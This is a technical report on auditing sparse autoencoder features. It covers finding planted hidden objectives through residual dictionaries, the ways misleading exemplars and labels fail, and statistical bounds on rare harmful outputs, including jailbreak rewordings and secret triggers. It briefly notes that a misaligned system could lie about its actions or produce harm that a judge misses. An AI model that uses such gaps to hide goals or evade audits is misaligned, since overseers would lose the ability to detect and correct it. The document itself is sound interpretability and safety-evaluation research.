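The reference atlas is a single dictionary of 65,536 features trained on the activations of four models at once. One encoder reads all four models' activations on the same text, and each model has its own decoder. To add a new model, researchers keep the atlas fixed and fit only a new decoder, which predicts the new model's activations from the atlas features. A second, smaller dictionary is then trained on the residual, the part of the activations that the new decoder fails to reconstruct. Atlas features can keep the descriptions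 and exemplars that researchers gave them earlier, but residual features need new ones.

Wu and Che tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. They left Mistral out of one atlas and Qwen out of the other, then used each omitted model as the new one. The rebuilt activations were noticeably worse for the new models.

| Model | Variance left unexplained | Change in next-token predictions (KL divergence, nats) | Rise in prediction loss (nats) |
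|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the atlas | 31–53% | 0.17–0.44 | 0.02–0.15 |
| Mistral, attached later | 59% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Qwen, attached later | 73% | 1.25 | 1.04 |

KL divergence is zero if replacing the real activations leaves the predictions unchanged. Wu and Che read Qwen's high figures as evidence that much of the model lies outside the atlas. That is partly right, because Qwen's unexplained variance rose from 53% when Qwen was one of the atlas models to 73% when it was not. But much of the residual was there even when the atlas included Qwen, so a feature may be in the residual only because the atlas reconstructs it badly.

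To test whether the residual reveals hidden goals, they trained small add-on weights that gave each new model one of three objectives: promoting the fictional dessert brand Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's epicycles, or advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then trained residual dictionaries on transcripts with and without the planted behaviour, and ranked the features by how much more active they were when the behaviour appeared. A feature related to the objective ranked first in all six runs, three with each model. In Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th in a dictionary trained jointly on Mistral and Llama. They did not retrain these alternatives for Qwen. Suppressing the top six residual features during generation cut the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none.

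These results are good for finding a known objective, but they do not show that an auditor could find an unknown one. The ranking requires transcripts sorted by whether they show the planted behaviour, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal would not have. The objectives were also artificial and conspicuous. In a less controlled test, the residual of the unmodified Qwen contained a cluster of features about emergency powers, media suspension and law and order. Suppressing this cluster reduced law-and-order framing from 100% to 42% of answers on selected social issues. Wu and Che treat the cluster as a difference between Qwen and the other four models, and note that it might disappear from the residual if the atlas included models with training more similar to Qwen's.

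The atlas's biggest limitation for auditing benign claims is that it treats whatever its models share as normal. Its shared features include ones for phishing requests and for severe violence and explosives. If all the models can help to make a weapon, the features involved will probably be in the atlas and so won't stand out as novel. Wu and Che give residual features high priority for review, though they say these are "not automatically unsafe". An auditor would therefore examine F sooner if it were in the residual. If F were in the atlas but none of the earlier studies had described it, the auditor would know only that other models have it too.

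## Collecting examples of a feature and testing what they predict

The screen found nothing suspicious about the hypothetical feature F, so the auditor next reads the text on which F fires, to spot obvious dangers and to make sure that later tests cover every kind of text where it is active. Most labelling pipelines would use about ten of F's 1,200 exemplars. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which studies how a pipeline's design changes its scores, describes using the ten highest-activating sentences as standard. Ten strong exemplars are often enough to show what a feature mostly responds to, but they can be badly misleading about everything else it responds to.

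### Why the strongest exemplars mislead

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, whose apparently clear meaning changed with the corpus. For neuron 221, the most strongly activating sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have written a confident description that failed on the other two.

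Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of sets chosen at random. But both also found one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, which has no reason to represent anything. This is probably because similar sentences lie close together in activation space, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be alike. The pattern changes with the corpus because each corpus occupies its own region of the space. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four corpora.

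The study was small, with 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and sparse autoencoder features may do better than neurons. But the geometric explanation applies to any direction, so a neat pattern in F's top ten examples would be weak evidence that F has one meaning.

The examples that activate a feature most strongly can be unrepresentative even within one corpus. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined a two-layer model's feature that responds to cues for repeating "board". For example, if a text has already mentioned a blackboard, the feature fires when "black" appears again. The researchers wrote a simple program to find such cases and compared its results with the feature's activations. Strong activations almost always fitted the pattern, but many weak ones did not.

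They still think the feature has a single meaning, and offer three mundane explanations for the weak activations: the program missed looser kinds of repetition, the dictionary had only about 16,000 features for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and superposition causes some interference. All three are plausible, but only the first would mean that the weak activations fit the pattern. If the dictionary is too small, a weak activation may help represent another concept that has no feature of its own, and an auditor can't assume that concept is harmless.

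### The feature that seemed to be about musicians

A description can also identify the topic of the exemplars accurately but omit what matters for safety. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Using 2,020 pairs of prompts, they compared each feature's activity on a harmful request with its activity on the same words inside a jailbreak, then ranked the features by how consistently their activity changed.

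The third-ranked feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a description about music artists and their accomplishments on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts automatically written feature labels. A second labelling method found no matching pattern. When Assogba and colleagues looked more closely at the feature's exemplars, they found that many of the passages about musicians also mentioned dangerous behaviour, harm or other sensitive topics.

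The label alone would have given an auditor no reason to worry about this feature. The feature stood out because it activated strongly on harmful requests but not at all on the same requests inside jailbreaks. This pattern is consistent with the feature helping the model recognise danger, but does not prove it.

The evidence from the exemplars is fairly weak. The paper gives no count of the passages that mention harm, and the researchers already knew that jailbreaks affected the feature when they went back to read them, which may have made them quicker to see danger. For F, the auditor could mix its exemplars with random texts from the same conversations and ask someone who doesn't know which is which to mark every mention of a declared harm. If the marks are much more common among F's exemplars, F deserves a closer look whatever its apparent topic.

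### Sampling the full range of activations

To get a more representative set of examples, the auditor chooses a sampling plan before reading any of them. For F, the auditor first sorts the 1,200 firings by strength and divides them into four bands of 300.

| Texts | Number to read | Number to test on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| F's strongest firings | 10 | 0 | Show the clearest pattern |
| Random firings from each band | 5 per band | 50 per band | Show whether the pattern holds when F fires weakly |
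| Random texts where F is silent | 0 | 100 | Reveal a pattern that is far too broad |
| Near misses | 0 | 100 | Reveal a pattern that is slightly too broad |

The texts for reading and for testing come from different conversations, so nobody can do well on the test by recognising a repeated passage. The 30 exemplars to read follow the method in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. That study used about 500,000 tokens for writing descriptions and another 500,000 for testing them. F would fire only about six times in each set, so it needs a much larger corpus.

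Near misses resemble the exemplars but do not activate F. The auditor can take some from places where a feature with a similar write direction fires, as in that study, and write others by hand. Kissane and colleagues wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a chalkboard and stopped it just before "board". Their feature did not fire, even though "board" was the obvious next word, but it did fire when they added an earlier mention of a chalkboard. This ruled out the simpler theory that the feature fires whenever the model predicts "board".

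The same feature shows why exemplars need enough context. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows each token with up to 32 tokens before it. If the first mention of the blackboard was 60 tokens earlier, a reader would see the word "black" without that mention and find no pattern. When F's exemplars look like noise, the auditor should try longer excerpts before concluding that they are noise.

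The auditor also needs to record where each exemplar came from. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several corpora. All of F's exemplars come from user conversations, but these include code, fiction, translation and homework, and the auditor can treat each as a separate corpus. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compares four corpora, and one of its test sets includes only features that fire in all four. This makes the comparison between pipelines fair, but an audit can't leave out features that fire in only one corpus.

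### Testing whether exemplars predict new firings

The usual test of a label can fail either because there is no pattern or because the pattern is hard to put into words. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that even a description as simple as "years between 2000 and 2003" is ambiguous, because people disagree about whether it includes 2000 and 2003.

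An auditor can avoid this problem by skipping the description. A person or a language model reads the 30 exemplars, then sees the 400 test texts in random order and picks the ones on which F should fire. The reader never has to say what the exemplars have in common. Two numbers summarise the result, and both carry over from the way Huang and colleagues score descriptions:

precision = correct picks / all picks

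recall = correct picks / all texts on which F fires

Suppose the reader picks 84 texts. F fires on 80 of them, so precision is 80/84, or 95%. But F fires on 200 texts in the test, so recall is only 80/200, or 40%. The results for each band show where the reader failed.

| Activation strength | Texts on which F fires | Correct picks | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest band | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Second band | 50 | 20 | 40% |
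| Third band | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Weakest band | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All bands | 200 | 80 | 40% |

An auditor who tested only the strongest band would have reported 90% recall and about 95% precision, and might have decided that F was well understood.

The low recall is the more serious problem for a claim that F is benign. Suppose recall is 40% and all the texts that the reader picked correctly are about train timetables. About 720 of F's 1,200 firings then don't fit the timetable pattern, and any of them could be in a conversation about malware, so we can't conclude that F has nothing to do with malware or weapons.

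Low precision would matter much less than low recall. If F fired on only 40% of the texts about timetables but never on anything else, the auditor would still know the subject of every text it fired on. But precision has to be above chance, because a reader who picked every text would have perfect recall without having learned anything about F.

The 95% precision also depends on the mix of texts in the test. The reader wrongly picked 4 of the 200 silent texts, or 2%. In the original sample, silent tokens outnumber F's firings by about 83,000 to one, so the same error rate would produce two million wrong picks and only 480 correct ones, for a precision of 0.02%. The real figure would probably be higher, because half of the silent texts in the test were near misses, but still far below 95%. Recall doesn't depend on this mix because it is calculated only from texts where F fires.

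Testing on purely random text would be worse. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. A random test set will probably contain neither, so a description that mentions only Socrates would get a perfect score by predicting no firings in that set. F fires so rarely that 1,000 random tokens would have only about a 1% chance of including a firing.

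### What automated explainers achieve

Early automated descriptions did poorly on precision and recall. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations on ten texts. Huang and colleagues tested 300 descriptions that scored at least 0.8, which put them among the best 0.6%. These descriptions averaged 0.64 for precision and 0.50 for recall. One neuron was described as responding to days of the week, but it fired on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday".

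The original scores barely correlated with these results (−0.1). Five of the ten texts contained the neuron's strongest activations and the other five were random. If a neuron is described as "2000 and 2001" but fires only on "2000", the mistake will show up only if one of the five random texts mentions 2001.

Newer systems test their own descriptions and revise them. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-5 propose four explanations of a feature, write new texts to test each one, and keep, change or drop each explanation depending on whether the feature fires. Neuronpedia described one Qwen3-4B feature as responding to negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't".

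Han and colleagues report generative accuracy, which measures how reliably texts written from a description activate the feature, and predictive accuracy, the usual test on held-out text. They tested ten features at each of four layers in three models.

| Descriptions | Generative accuracy, by layer | Predictive accuracy, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.09–0.75 | 0.52–0.70 |
| SAGE | 0.23–0.97 | 0.65–0.83 |

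The improvement is much larger for generative accuracy, which is closer to precision than to recall. A description can get a perfect score by naming one thing that reliably activates the feature, even if it omits everything else that does. SAGE also starts from the ten strongest exemplars, so it is unlikely to propose an explanation for weak activations that look nothing like them.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training a model to write descriptions from which another model can produce texts that activate the feature. The model being trained receives only the feature's write direction. During training, the other model writes several texts from each description, and the description's score is the highest activation any of them produces. A description can score well even if only one text strongly activates the feature, so the training favours finding a strong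 trigger over describing every kind of text that activates the feature.

SAEExplainer is good at finding text that triggers a feature. Its descriptions had higher generative accuracy than those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at all six layers tested, though they reached only 27% to 58%. For one feature, it generated a description about the programming language Dart, and a text based on that description produced an activation of 135.5, when the highest on record for that feature was 80.6. An auditor could use a tool like this to find inputs that activate F more strongly than anything in the sample.

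A description based on the write direction could in principle reveal an effect that examples of the feature do not show. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained models to describe features from their write directions alone. The best model's descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's 52% to 81% of the time, depending on the set of features, while those from some smaller models agreed less than 10% of the time.

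These figures are weak evidence about unlabeled features. Meng and colleagues trained and tested only on features whose Neuronpedia descriptions had passed a quality filter, and they caution that agreement with those descriptions doesn't make a new one correct. The training descriptions also came from strong exemplars, so the model may have learned to guess what a feature's strongest exemplars look like. It would produce a fluent description of F even if F had no pattern. The auditor can treat that description as a hypothesis and measure its recall on the 200 test firings.

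*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that descriptions predicted activation slightly less well for the most active features than for the rest. It tested more than 28,000 features from over 600 autoencoders. For each question, a model read a feature's description and ranked three texts by how strongly they should activate the feature, with one text each from the low, medium and high parts of its range. Guessing would get the order right 17% of the time. The quarter of features with the largest share of total activation scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%. The gap is small, and two of the seven autoencoder designs didn't show it clearly, but an auditor still shouldn't assume that the unexplained features are the minor ones.

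### What a feature responds to and what it does

Even a reader with perfect recall would have learned only what F responds to in the sampled conversations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes two features in Pythia-160M, one that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire on the same token. Yet when the researchers steered the model with each feature's write direction on 18 prompts, both usually made the same target word more likely, and their overall effects were very similar (cosine 0.94). Nobody could have predicted this from the exemplars. Similarly, F could fire only on train timetables and still push the model towards a hazardous output. The auditor can find this out only by changing F's activation and measuring the effect.

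## How much can be ruled out about rare activations

The auditor has read a random sample of F's firings, along with the model's replies, and found no declared harm. But in use, F will fire far more often than anyone can read. A simple statistical rule gives an upper bound on how common hazardous firings could be among the unread ones. This bound is very loose for rare harms, so researchers have developed methods that search for rare events more efficiently than random reading.

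### The rule of three

Call a firing hazardous if the model goes on to produce an output on the declared list. If a share p of F's firings are hazardous, one random firing is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent firings are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants the largest p that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

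p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which is common in medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. Its origin is unclear. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

If the auditor reads 300 of F's firings and all are clean, up to 1% of its firings could still be hazardous, which just meets the limit in F's claim. The claim covers only harms that F causes, and reading can't show causation. But the harms F causes can't outnumber the harms that follow its firings, so the 1% bound applies to them too. A single hazardous firing among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and F would fail.

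The 300 firings have to be a random draw. F's ten strongest exemplars don't count, because the auditor picked them for their strength.

### What 1% means for a large service

In a service that processes 10¹² tokens a day, F would fire 12 million times a day, because it fires on 12 tokens in every million. If 1% of those firings were hazardous, there would be 120,000 hazardous firings a day. To get the limit below one a day, the auditor needs 12,000,000 × 3/n < 1, which means more than 36 million clean readings. Collecting that many firings would take three days of the service's entire traffic. At ten seconds each, one person would need about fifty years of full-time work to read them.

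The 120,000 figure is an upper bound, and the true number may well be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can overstate how often unobserved harms occur. An auditor who reports the upper bound should say that it mostly reflects how few activations anyone has read.

The rule also applies to features that never fired. If a feature did not fire on any of the 100 million tokens, and the tokens were independent, it could still fire on up to 3 in every 100 million, or 30,000 times a day in this service. The auditor would have no exemplars of these firings.

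### Why the real limit may be higher

The calculation assumes that the firings a reader examines are independent random draws from those that will occur in use, and that the reader recognises every hazard, but none of these assumptions is quite true.

Firings in the same conversation tend to resemble each other. If F fires on one line of a program, it may fire on the next ten lines for the same reason. Survey statisticians often correct for this with an effective sample size:

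effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of readings from each conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 300 readings come from 60 conversations, five from each, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the effective sample to 100 and raises the limit from 1% to about 3%. If the five readings always agree, the effective sample is 60 and the limit is 5%. The auditor can avoid most of this loss by reading one firing per conversation. But a conversation with a hundred firings then counts the same as one with a single firing, so the limit applies to conversations more than to firings. Conversations can also resemble each other, as when thousands start from the same company's template.

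Readers also miss some hazards. If a reader recognises a share s of them, a firing looks clean with probability 1 − sp, and the limit becomes 3/(sn). A reader who catches 80% of hazards needs 375 clean readings to reach a limit of 1%, and one who catches 50% needs 600. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about drug trials, where a report of no adverse events means little unless we know how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

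The correction works only if misses are random. A reader who sees the model's reply but no record of its actions can't tell whether the model lied about what it did, and more readings of the reply alone would never reveal the lie. Language models can read replies much faster than people, but they also make mistakes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) warns that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that a language model judge fails to detect.

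The conversations in the sample may also differ from those in deployment. If 2% of F's deployed firings occur in a coding agent's logs and the sample contains no such logs, the auditor can't rule out that all of those firings are hazardous. The overall limit is then about 3%.

Smaller differences, such as wording, may matter too. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to write jailbreaks, and estimated how often several models would answer harmfully. Phi-4's estimated probability of answering harmfully was about one in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the worst of its 25 rewordings. These requests were openly harmful, so ordinary conversations may be less sensitive to wording, but the result makes it hard to assume that next year's users will produce the same hazard rate as this year's.

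An attacker who knows a secret trigger, as in the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, chooses prompts deliberately, so the assumption of random draws fails completely. The claim about F must therefore still exclude attack prompts, no matter how many ordinary conversations are clean.

### Correcting for 65,536 features

A test that requires 300 clean readings passes a feature that is just over the 1% limit about 5% of the time. That may be acceptable for one feature, but if 1,000 of the dictionary's features are just over the limit, about 50 will pass.

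To keep the chance of passing even one such feature below 5%, the auditor can divide the 5% among all 65,536 features. Each feature's test then has to satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05/65,536

The logarithm of the right-hand side is about −14.1, so the limit becomes 14.1/n. This correction is valid even if the features' results depend on each other, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends similar flexibility in small clinical studies, where researchers may want a significance level other than 5%.

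| Clean readings of F | Limit if F is the only feature tested | Hazardous firings possible a day | Limit if F is one of 65,536 | Hazardous firings possible a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 120,000 | 4.7% | 560,000 |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 30,000 | 1.2% | 140,000 |
| 36 million | 1 in 12 million | 1 | 1 in 2.6 million | 5 |

The correction multiplies the required readings by less than five, a small increase considering how many features it covers. Extending it to all 36 layers would raise 14.1 only to 17.7. But with the correction, F needs about 1,410 clean readings to meet the 1% limit, and the sample contains only 1,200 firings. The auditor has to collect more text, accept a looser limit or find a better way to look for rare hazards.

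### Sampling from a more dangerous distribution

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced low probability estimation for language models, the problem of estimating how often a model's output has some property when that happens too rarely for random sampling to be useful. With a method that solved this problem, an auditor could distinguish a hazard that occurs once in 10¹⁰ inputs from one that occurs once in 10²⁰, though both rates look like zero in any ordinary sample.

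One solution is importance sampling. The auditor draws texts from an altered distribution in which hazards are more common, then gives each text a weight that corrects for the alteration. If p(t) is the probability of text t in ordinary use, q(t) is its probability in the altered distribution, and H(t) is 1 for a hazardous result and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n texts is

(1/n) Σ H(tᵢ) p(tᵢ)/q(tᵢ)

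Suppose every hazard comes from one kind of text, which makes up one in a million ordinary texts and one in ten altered ones. Each hazard the auditor finds gets a weight of 10⁻⁶/10⁻¹, or 10⁻⁵. If 100 of 1,000 altered texts are hazardous, the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000, which is 10⁻⁶. Random sampling would need millions of texts to get a comparable result.

If the altered distribution can produce every hazardous text, the average estimate over many runs is correct, but the estimate from a single run can still be far too low. For example, if a second kind of hazardous text is common in ordinary use but almost never appears in the altered distribution, most runs will contain none of it. Their estimates will look precise but omit most of the risk.

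Wu and Hilton's better method for their larger models chooses the altered distribution with a score s(t) that rises as the text gets closer to producing the rare output:

q(t) ∝ p(t) exp(s(t)/T)

T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. Their score is the model's logit for a target token, the raw number that the model converts into that token's probability. The search starts from one text and repeatedly picks a random position. It then proposes a replacement token using the gradient, which estimates how much each possible replacement would raise the score. An acceptance rule makes the search visit texts in proportion to q(t). A simpler version adjusts each token position separately, so it can miss cases where two tokens matter only in combination.

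"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested its estimation methods on models with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of artificial text, such as random hexadecimal characters and Spanish words in random order. For each kind of text, it chose 256 target tokens that the model ranked first on a fraction of random texts between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. It measured those fractions with 4.3 billion random texts, then gave each method a budget of 65,536 runs of the model. Both kinds of importance sampling did better than the other methods on the paper's scoring measure.

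One of those alternatives works with activations instead of searching for text. It takes activations from just before the output, splits each one into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder, and pairs every part with every remainder. With 65,536 real activations this gives 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may not be true of real activations. It could still work where a search is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. One could estimate the probability of a particular hash by treating the output as random, even though nobody could find an input that produces it.

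### Harmful replies to the same text

So far each text has been either hazardous or clean, but a language model usually chooses its words at random, so the same text can get a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests and compared each model's single most predictable reply with 10,000 random ones. Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, while at least one of its 10,000 random replies was harmful for 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

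A reviewer who reads one reply for each of F's exemplars will almost certainly mark a firing as clean if the model gives a harmful reply after it only one time in 10,000. The rule of three still puts an upper bound on the average rate of harmful replies across firings, but it doesn't identify which firings are dangerous.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each request. They make an unsafe version of the model by steering its activations away from refusal, collect its replies, and use a judge model to mark the harmful ones. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. To keep the two models close enough for the weights to be reliable, the researchers can mix the models' next-token probabilities, or generate the first few tokens with the unsafe model and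 the rest with the original. They choose these settings using a tenth of the requests.

Their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 replies, when a random sample of that size would contain 0.05 harmful replies on average. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, though on only 20 questions each. The brute-force check used 10,000 replies, so it provides little evidence about probabilities below 10⁻⁴. One estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², and a check of that size could not show whether it was right.

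An auditor could apply this method to each of F's 1,200 contexts and get 1,200 estimates of how close the model comes to a declared harm, instead of 1,200 clean readings. Angell and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders could also supply the unsafe version of a model, so it is natural to try steering the model with F's own write direction. They did not test their suggestion, and the estimate would be poor if steering with F produced different harms from those the model produces on its own.

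### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If s is a score that reaches zero when the event happens, and L₁, L₂ and so on are increasing levels below zero, then

Pr(s ≥ 0) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ Lₖ)

Each factor can be large enough to measure even if the product is tiny. If the chance of passing each level is 40%, the chance of passing all 23 levels is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

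*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this to activations in Wu and Hilton's three models. Its score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token.

1. They start with 2,000 activations from ordinary text and set the first level so that about 40% pass.
2. They discard the activations that fail and copy the others until there are 2,000 again.
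3. They move each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level, so that the copies spread out.
4. They set a new level and repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that passed.

They also changed how to score the estimates. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined for an estimate of exactly zero, so they first adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities. An auditor would not have those. Parulekar and Liu use a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true probability P and an estimate E, it is

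∫ (t − P)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = P to t = E

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how much more heavily underestimates are penalized than overestimates. At α = 1.5, the two errors are penalized about equally. At α = 2, an estimate ten times too low has nearly five times the loss of one ten times too high. Weighting the losses makes a tenfold error count about the same at any rarity. The table gives the average losses over the eight kinds of text, where lower is better.

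| Method | 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 4 layers, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, whole text | 456 | 453 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 225 | 443 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Recombined activations | 67 | 54 | 47 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's tests but worst in Parulekar and Liu's. It often found no text that produced the target token and returned zero, which the new loss penalises heavily. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the public code for recombining activations, which improved that method's results.

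Recombination does best at α = 2 because its estimates tend to be too high. Overestimating is the safer mistake for an auditor, but the method showed this tendency on these small models and it may not hold elsewhere.

The splitting method can also produce estimates that are far too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. Its random steps must follow an assumed distribution of ordinary activations, and the estimate depends on how often that distribution produces extreme values. In a test with 12 target tokens on hexadecimal text, the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low for one token with the default heavy-tailed distribution, and for 11 tokens with a normal distribution.

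Agreement between repeated runs is almost no evidence that an estimate is correct. When Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times on each of 264 targets, the runs typically agreed to within about 25%, while the errors varied between targets by factors of five to more than a thousand. They describe the method as a source of diagnostic evidence and say its estimates are not certified limits.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

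*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to estimate what will happen in a much larger deployment. It measures the probability of a harmful output for every query in the test, even when the actual reply was harmless, and tracks how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

For a query with harm probability p, they calculate a score

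ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores fall near a straight line:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores. To forecast the worst of n queries, it sets the share to 1/n, solves for ψ and converts ψ back into a probability. Each tenfold increase in n divides −ln p by the same constant.

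Suppose the auditor measures the harm probability in 1,000 of F's contexts and finds that about one in 100 exceeds 0.0001% and one in 1,000 exceeds 0.01%. A tenfold increase in contexts has divided −ln p by 1.5. If the line stays straight, the forecast is as follows:

| Contexts in which F fires | Harm probability in the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
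| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 12 million (one day) | 17% |

A reader would see nothing wrong in any of the 1,000 contexts, but the worst context encountered in a day is forecast to produce a harmful output about one time in six.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

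These results are good enough to identify models or features that need attention, but not to show that a harm stays under a limit. A forecast that is too low a third of the time gives much weaker protection than a 95% limit. The tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the sample, while extrapolating from 1,000 contexts to 12 million means a 12,000-fold increase. Most of the misuse experiments also measured only the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, because sampling many full replies took too much computation.

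Angell and colleagues address that last problem by combining extrapolation with their own estimates of harmful replies. They measured 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% fairly accurately. This was an easy test, since the second group was only about twice as large as the first. They also split the requests at random, so nearly every request in the second group would have had closely related requests in the first.

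Neither study tested a change in the kind of query. A straight line fitted to ten points also can't predict a separate hazard that appears once in ten million contexts and is unrelated to the others. If F had a secret trigger, the ten highest scores would probably not reflect it.

### Searching for the worst input

The auditor can look directly for text that activates F as strongly as possible, instead of estimating a frequency. The search starts from any text and uses the same gradients as Wu and Hilton's importance sampling to estimate how much each possible token replacement would raise F's activation. It then tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats. Wu and Hilton adapted their method from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks this way.

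The search may find that F fires strongly on instructions for making malware, which 1,200 ordinary exemplars might never have shown. But Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can mislead in both directions. It can find an input so strange that nobody would ever type it, or miss a common hazard by getting stuck or searching the wrong kind of input. A search that finds nothing doesn't give the auditor a number like 3/n, because nobody knows how likely it was to find a hazard if there was one.

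Maximising F's activation may also be the wrong goal. The text that activates F most strongly could be harmless, while a weak activation could contribute to a declared harm in some contexts. A better search would look for texts where F fires and the model's reply is hazardous. This search is harder because its score would have to reflect the whole reply and the judge's assessment of it.

Wu and Hilton note that any method of finding harmful inputs can become a form of importance sampling if one can compute the weights p(t)/q(t). The search results can then contribute to a frequency estimate. Without the weights, a list of bad inputs shows that hazards exist but not how often they occur.

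### From rare outputs to rare firings

All four studies estimate rare outputs, and none tests its method on the activations of a sparse autoencoder feature. Feature activations should be easier to estimate in some ways. F fires when its encoder value, r · x + b, is above zero. When F doesn't fire, this value still shows how close it came, so the auditor can use it directly as the score for importance sampling or splitting. The auditor also has to run the model only as far as layer 18, and nobody has to judge a reply. If the dictionary keeps only the 50 strongest features on each token, the auditor would have to replace zero with a threshold that depends on the other features.

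This would be most useful for features that never fired in the sample. The auditor could take the highest values of r · x + b from 100 million tokens and extrapolate to estimate how often it would reach zero. Jones and colleagues fitted their lines to harm probabilities, though, and there is no particular reason to expect the same formula to work for these values. A feature might also stay far below zero on all ordinary text and fire only on one unusual string, which no extrapolation from ordinary text could predict.

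F's firing rate is already known from 1,200 firings, but the auditor needs the rate of hazardous firings, and estimating that involves all the difficulties of estimating rare outputs. Wu and Hilton's tests used texts whose tokens are independent of each other, which makes p(t) easy to calculate. Tokens in real conversations depend on each other, although a second language model that writes realistic conversations could supply the probabilities. The rare event in their tests was a single token, whereas working malware takes thousands of tokens. An artificial activation made by recombination or splitting may not correspond to any text that a user could write, so a hazard found that way might be impossible in practice.

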